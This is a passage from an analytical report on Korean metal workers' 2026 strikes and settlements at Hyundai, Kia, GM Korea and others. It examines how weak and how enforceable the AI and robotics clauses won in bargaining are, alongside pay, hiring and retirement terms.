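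The two positions are more compatible than Hong allowed. Workers who cannot refuse to be recorded have little power to set a price, so the right Hong wanted would strengthen Yang's claim to a share of the wealth. Yang also spoke of a public fund for jobs rather than payments to recorded workers. The difference would matter if Hyundai filmed 50 of its own assembly workers to train Atlas and the robot then replaced 50 subcontracted workers who sort parts. Payments for the recordings would go to the assembly workers, who would still have jobs. A fund could help the subcontracted workers, but Yang did not explain who would pay into it or how much.

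Hong also worried about the workers who stay. He used the term "digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who timed factory tasks around 1900 to find the fastest way of doing them. Cameras, wearable devices and sensors could measure every gesture, glance and break by the second, Hong wrote, and companies would use them to make people work harder. He expected this to be more common than replacing workers completely. That is plausible for the next few years, because companies have little experience with humanoid robots on real production lines, but the logistics carts show that machines can take over a task completely.

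Hong's charge that the KCTU has no strategy fits the confederation's leaders better than its members. The metal workers' draft clauses and the right of consent that Park wanted come close to what Hong demanded. The confederation had also backed the January call for rights and remedies for people affected by AI. Yang could have raised these demands in the television debate. In the exchanges Hong quotes, Yang asked for more dialogue and a share of the proceeds, but did not say which uses of AI the KCTU would refuse.

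## What the strikes and settlements of 2026 produced

The KMWU's company branches had been more specific than Yang about which uses of AI they would refuse, and they could strike to put pressure on employers. The GM Korea branch reached a deal in July, and the Hyundai Motor and Kia branches reached theirs on 25 August. Hyundai agreed to keep its branch informed about new technology, and Kia signed a joint pledge on job security. As far as is known, no large employer accepted the two procedural demands made in March, which were notice before AI is introduced and a joint assessment of its effects.

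### A summer of strikes

At its rally in Seoul on 10 June, the union threatened a general strike for 15 July if employers did not make concessions on AI and subcontracting. Two days later the Hyundai branch declared that its own talks had broken down, as Choi (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations*. A branch official complained that management had made no acceptable offer, especially on pay, and kept repeating that business was difficult, according to Kim (2026) in *Hyundai Motor union, wage negotiations break down*.

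Members then voted on whether to strike. At Hyundai, 86.65 per cent of all 39,668 members voted in favour on 24 June, according to 메트로신문's *'순이익 30% 성과급 요구' 현대차 노조, 파업 86.65% 찬성…중노위 결정 분수령* (2026). At GM Korea, the share was 94.96 per cent on 18 June, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers in South Korea take strike action* (2026). The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation and is hostile to the union, but Lee's *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* (2026) reported that the GM Korea branch had secured the legal right to strike by 10 July.

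Hyundai workers began striking on 13 July, stopping work for two hours on each shift. The GM Korea branch announced that its members would refuse early-morning shifts, overtime and weekend work from the same day.

It is unclear how many people took part in the union-wide strike on 15 July. IndustriALL announced the day before that the KMWU, with its 180,000 members, would walk out, but that figure is the union's total membership, not a count of strikers. Hyundai workers were already stopping for two hours a shift that day over their own dispute, so even an accurate count would not separate the two strikes. The Kia branch probably stayed at work, since in late August the company was still on course for a sixth straight year without a strike.

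The union's Hyundai branch struck 15 times between 13 July and 21 August, for 60 hours in all. The last strike lasted a full eight-hour shift, the first of that length since 2016. Because both daily shifts took part, the production lines stopped for 120 hours (최, 2026, *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*). People in the industry estimate the loss at 55,200 vehicles, or 460 per hour of stoppage, and more than 2.3 trillion won (about 1.7 billion US dollars) in sales. Hyundai may recover part of it, since both sides promised to concentrate on production in the second half of the year.

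### Demands and results

| Employer | AI clause the union wanted | What the employer agreed | Members' vote | What the clause creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' association (central agreement) | Notice and joint assessment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hyundai Motor | Guaranteed jobs and conditions, compulsory prior consultation | To share progress on new technology; 500 hires | 31 August, 61.6 per cent in favour | A loose duty to inform and a definite duty to hire |
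| Kia | Guarantee of total employment when new technology arrives | To "strive" for job security | Due on 28 August, result unclear | A statement of intent |
| GM Korea | Joint decision on AI, committee on suppliers' automation | Unclear | Approved on 28 July | No known duty or committee |
| Hyundai Steel | The union's common demand | Unclear; talks deadlocked in June | Unclear | Unclear |
| HD Hyundai Heavy Industries | The union's common demand | Unclear; talks opened in June | Unclear | Unclear |

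The central talks are the most important gap, because the union could have won its procedural clauses as a general rule there. But even full acceptance in those talks would not have bound any of the three carmakers in the table.

### Hyundai

Hyundai and the union agreed that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's competitiveness, according to iNews24's *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (2026). They also agreed to share progress on new businesses and technologies, and to work together on raising productivity and improving the company's rules. Hyundai's announcement stressed the agreement on the need for physical AI and robotics, the point on which the company had most to gain, and 이데일리 used that agreement as its headline.

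A duty to share progress is far from the branch's January statement that Atlas was unwelcome under any circumstances, and weaker than the compulsory prior consultation the branch was still asking for in early August. It gives the union information, the lowest of the four degrees of say, and the word "progress" suggests that a project is already under way when the union hears of it.

The deal may even be weaker than what Hyundai was ready to sign before the strikes. On 6 July, 이데일리 reported that the two sides were close to a special accord under which the company would consult the union on AI and several new businesses. Seven weeks later, iNews24 described the deal as involving sharing and joint effort but did not mention consultation. The negotiators may have dropped the stronger term, or iNews24 may have left it out when summarizing the text. The second explanation remains possible because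 뉴스웨이 reported that the deal created a framework for the two sides to consult on changes to jobs.

If Hyundai decided in 2029 to buy 30 Atlas robots to sort parts at Ulsan, management could sign the purchase contract in January, tell the branch in June that the project was going well, and install the robots in September. That would satisfy the reported clause, because management would have shared its progress. The branch's demand would have required management to consult before signing, when the two sides could still discuss a smaller number or a different task.

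In the clause, the union also accepts that robots are essential and says it is willing to help raise productivity. If the branch later refuses Atlas on a particular line, management can cite this. The branch can reply that needing robots in general does not settle how many go where, or on what terms. Still, management can use the statement immediately, while the union cannot use its right to information until there is a new project.

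### The 500 hires

Hyundai also promised to recruit 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. 이 reported in *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* (2026) that the recruits were meant to replace retiring workers and staff new plants, and that the union had repeatedly asked for them.

The hiring gives workers some job security, but none of the reported terms slows or speeds up automation. 뉴스웨이's view that the union traded the pace of change for job security is therefore only half convincing. Hyundai did not promise to delay Atlas, and it had no schedule for humanoid robots in Korea that the union could have agreed to speed up. The company also needed some of these workers if it was opening plants while older staff retired.

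The branch had asked Hyundai to fill the vacancies left by attrition, which would require far more than 500 recruits. If the ages of the branch's 39,668 members were spread evenly from 25 to 60, about 1,130 would retire each year, or 1,700 in the eighteen months that the hiring covers. The 500 recruits would replace fewer than a third of them. The real share depends on the members' ages and on any other hiring. Because the number of recruits is fixed, Hyundai does not have to hire more if retirements are higher than expected.

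Hyundai's rebuilding plans may give the branch more influence than the AI clause does. The company is going to rebuild its Plant 1 and a production line called Line 42, and iNews24 expected this to lead to large-scale transfers of workers. The labour ministry considers planned transfers a mandatory subject of bargaining, so the branch could raise staffing, retraining and the pace of work on the rebuilt lines. If the new lines have more robots than the old ones, the two sides would in effect be bargaining over automation, although Hyundai could still decide by itself which machines to use.

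### Kia and GM Korea

Kia's agreement on jobs was separate from its pay deal and also covered the prevention of serious accidents. According to iNews24, the two sides agreed to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to strive to turn stronger competitiveness into job security. The branch had wanted a clause that made total employment a condition of new technology, but the agreement treated job security as a goal that depended on the company doing well.

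If Kia installed robots and then cut its workforce by 500 through retirement in a bad year, it would breach a guarantee of total employment. Under the August wording, however, management could say that it had tried to stay competitive and that sales had fallen. An arbitrator would have no standard for judging whether Kia had kept its promise, because the promise contains no number, date or task.

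Kia's deal was much more exact about money. Workers were to get 100,000 won more a month in basic pay, bonuses of 400 per cent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won in cash, and 47 company shares. Kia also agreed to give 4 billion won (about 3 million dollars) to a fund for local communities and vulnerable people. The branch signed a day before a planned strike, so the threat had some effect, but it is hard to see any in the wording about jobs.

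Union members at GM Korea approved a settlement on 28 July that raised monthly basic pay by 92,000 won and included a bonus of 15 million won. In early July, according to Lee, the branch had wanted a raise of 149,600 won, a bonus of about 30 million won and a commitment to build new models in Korea. The company had offered a raise of 75,000 won and a bonus of 10 million won, with nothing on new models. Lee's list of the branch's main demands on 10 July does not include AI, though Kwon had reported the dispute over Glean only two weeks earlier. AI had evidently become less urgent than pay and the future of the plants.

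It is unclear whether the settlement covers Glean or automation at suppliers. If it does, the clause had little effect on the office staff. In November 오 wrote that the company had introduced checks on individual use of Glean without collective bargaining or labour-management consultation. If the office chapter had had a working right to joint decision, or even to notice of changes, it could have objected that GM Korea was breaking its agreement. 오 appealed to general principles of bargaining instead. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the branch did not get the say it had asked for in June.

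### Steelmakers and shipbuilders

AI received less attention at the steelmakers and shipyards. The Hyundai Steel union declared its talks deadlocked in June, after seven rounds in which management made no counter-offer. Herald Business' *Union demands 150% bonus hike; management submits no counter-offer* gave the most prominence to the demand for a higher bonus. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and its union began twice-weekly talks on 9 June. Herald Business reported that both sides promised at the first meeting to work for stable management and employment. This promise was a courtesy and does not bind either side.

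Some talks in heavy industry were still dragging on in October, mainly because of disputes over the retirement age and new hiring, according to *올해 타결해도 내년엔 원점…반복 교섭의 덫* (정, 2026). Unions wanted secure jobs, and companies feared higher labour costs and an oversized workforce. Robots could make both sides more stubborn, because a company that expects to automate is less willing to commit to employing people for decades. But the dispute was over how long workers could stay and how many would be hired, so a clause on notice or assessment would not have resolved it.

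A union in the rival metal federation called the September strikes at the steelmaker POSCO, which were not part of the KMWU's campaign. They were the first in the company's 58-year history, but only about 120 workers joined the first strike and 240 the second, according to World Socialist Web Site's *South Korean steel and shipbuilding workers hold partial strikes* (2026). The reported demands were higher pay, bonuses and shares.

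### Three tests of the clauses

A clause on AI helps workers most if it binds the employer before the machine or program arrives, if someone can enforce it, and if it covers subcontracted workers. The known terms at Hyundai and Kia are weak by these standards.

| Clause | Binds before installation? | Can the union enforce it? | Covers subcontracted workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai: share progress on new technology | No reported deadline | Only against a complete refusal to share | No reported provision |
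| Hyundai: 500 production hires | Not tied to any installation | Yes, because it has numbers and dates | Only those whom Hyundai happens to recruit |
| Kia: strive for job security | No | Hardly, because it sets no measurable result | No reported provision |

The Hyundai information clause is harder to enforce than it looks, because its wording sets no standard for how much information is enough. Telling the branch nothing for two years would plainly be a breach, but if management gave a ten-minute briefing every six months, the branch would have to show that this was too little. The branch might also be unable to strike over a breach, since the law allows strikes over breaches only on certain subjects. A promise to brief the branch at least 60 days before signing any contract for robots would have been much easier to enforce, and the company would have given up little beyond some secrecy.

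오 wrote in November that most AI clauses in collective agreements were abstract and declaratory. He contrasted them with the American teachers' agreement with Anthropic, which sets out specific practices in such detail that its drafters must have known them from the classroom. The Kia clause fits his description well. The Hyundai clause fits it on AI but not on hiring, where the branch asked for something that companies and unions have long known how to count.

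The metal workers could draft in the same way, since they know which aisles the robot carts cross and which tasks a contractor's staff do. The union was still preparing its model clauses in April, only weeks before company talks began, with Hyundai's first session on 6 May. With more time, the union might have written more exact demands, though they would still have needed management's agreement.

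Subcontracted workers gained least. The first demand of the July strike was bargaining with their principal employers. IndustriALL cited a labour ministry survey in which subcontracted workers earned 65.2 per cent of what directly employed workers earned. Regular workers' pay had also grown faster, by 15.3 per cent against 6 per cent for non-regular workers. The reported terms at Hyundai and Kia include nothing specific for employees of other firms. 뉴스웨이 mentioned only that Hyundai and its union branch intended to keep discussing cooperation with suppliers.

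One reason is that the company branches negotiate for their own members, whose interests can differ from those of subcontracted workers. At POSCO, an official of the rival union said its members' grievances included management's decision to hire subcontracted workers directly, at least because the company had made that decision alone. A union branch at a carmaker might likewise accept robots in a contractor's warehouse in return for guaranteed jobs on its own line. There is no evidence of such a deal in 2026, but the agreed clauses would not prevent one.

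### How much AI mattered

Lee argued in mid-July that the carmakers' unions now cared more about work after automation than about raises. Some evidence from the talks supports this. A car industry official told Lee that demands for AI-related job guarantees had made the year's negotiations "significantly more complicated" and an early settlement harder. Hyundai's management also considered the subject important enough to include in the deal and in its public statement.

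The course of the dispute suggests that AI was not the main cause of the strikes. The Hyundai branch broke off talks in June mainly because management had made no offer on pay. By 6 July, a week before the first stoppage, the two sides were close to agreement on AI but far apart on the retirement age and hiring. On the day of the members' vote, 최 listed the issues that had divided them as pay and performance bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers, the retirement age and the regular bonus, without including AI.

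The changes in Hyundai's offer also show where the strikes had most effect. These were the main terms in mid-July, as World Socialist Web Site reported them, and in the deal:

| Subject | Union's demand | Company's offer in July | Deal of 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly basic pay | 149,600 won more | 80,000 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30 per cent of net profit | 350 per cent of monthly pay, 10 million won and 15 shares | 400 per cent, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
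| Regular bonus | From 750 to 800 per cent | No increase reported | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| Retirement age | Up to 65 | No change reported | Later retirement if the law changes |
| AI | Guaranteed jobs and conditions | Consultation close to agreement | Shared information and joint effort |

The strikes brought more money. The gap between the union's demand on basic pay and the 100,000 won was larger than it looks, because the 100,000 won includes automatic raises for length of service and the demand excluded them. Hyundai also dropped ten damages claims and asset seizures against the union over past disputes, which helped the people facing them. The last terms on AI look no stronger than those of early July.

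The published lists of disputes are an imperfect guide to what union members cared about, because a strike over pay is legally safer than one over robots. A branch that cared a great deal about Atlas would still have good reason to put pay first in its public statements. The demand for hiring was also partly about automation, since new recruits keep the workforce from shrinking as machines arrive. AI probably mattered more to members than 최's list suggests, but it does not seem to have kept them on strike.

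정 reported an expert's view that yearly talks make both sides fight over immediate gains and neglect longer-term ones. This helps explain the result. Hyundai workers get higher pay within weeks, but the group plans to use Atlas robots in production no earlier than 2028, starting in Georgia. A 58-year-old worker might never work beside one. The AI clause could be worth more to a 30-year-old than the extra 20,000 won a month, but each has a single vote on the whole package.

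### The cost to employers

Before the strikes, carmakers feared that disruptions could cost hundreds of billions of won. The industry estimated that Hyundai alone lost several times that much in sales. The stoppages also cost workers pay and put suppliers under financial pressure, and both sides gave these as reasons for settling. *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도* (함, 2026) described a compromise in which each side stepped back for practical gains and future survival.

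The warnings about the strikes were therefore justified, but they are weak evidence about the cost of AI safeguards. Since the two sides were close to an agreement on AI before the first stoppage, disputes over pay, bonuses and retirement must have caused most of the losses. Business critics had also warned in March that notice and assessment would disrupt Hyundai's plans for Atlas. The company avoided both, so that warning was not tested in 2026.

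### The charge of a sell-out

Criticism from the left was harsher. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) accused the KMWU of limiting the strikes, isolating workers at different companies and ending the dispute just as it began to hurt Hyundai. It noted that the pay rise was much closer to the company's offer than to the union's demand, and doubted the promises on hiring and retirement because they lay in the future.

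According to the site, 19,183 members voted for the deal, 11,914 voted against it and 69 cast invalid ballots. Its figure for total membership, 39,668, matches 메트로신문's from June, and its date for the vote matches 최's report. On these numbers, 61.6 per cent of voters accepted the deal. The margin was 7,269 votes, so the site exaggerated in calling the result close. But 8,502 members did not vote, so only 48 per cent of the branch voted for the deal, compared with almost 87 per cent for the strike. Many members were plainly disappointed or indifferent, although the figures do not show whether AI was a reason.

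Some of the other accusations are less well supported. The site reported that Hyundai had rejected an increase in regular bonuses, but 최 reported that the two sides had put it off until 2027. The hiring promise has exact numbers, so members will know by the end of 2028 whether Hyundai has kept it. The promise on retirement is weaker, because it depends on the National Assembly.

The complaint about isolation is partly right. The union held a joint rally for car workers outside Hyundai's headquarters in Seoul on 21 August, but GM Korea's members had already settled by then, and Kia's branch reached its own deal four days later without striking. Each branch made its own terms on AI, and the union lost the chance to insist on one clause for all three companies. But a common clause might have taken longer to win, and GM Korea's workers were more immediately worried about whether their plants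 would get new models.

Critics have a stronger case against the AI terms than against the pay. The Hyundai branch had asked for guaranteed jobs and a say before robots arrived, but it accepted a statement that robots were essential and a right to be informed about them. Hong argued in October that unions should not treat their right to refuse technology as a bargaining card. He was criticising Yang's remarks on television, but his objection also applies to the Hyundai deal. Supporters of the deal could answer that the branch never had a legal right to refuse Atlas, so it gave up only a negotiating position, and that it got 500 jobs and more pay in the same package.

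The branch will have another chance to seek a binding rule on notice in 2027, when it negotiates the collective agreement, the natural place for such a rule. Hyundai's 2026 talks were formally about wages, and the two sides have already postponed the regular bonus to the 2027 negotiations. Those negotiations should take place before the first Atlas robots start work in Georgia. Kia's 2026 round covered both wages and the collective agreement but still produced only a pledge to strive, so reopening the agreement will not be enough by itself to secure a binding rule.
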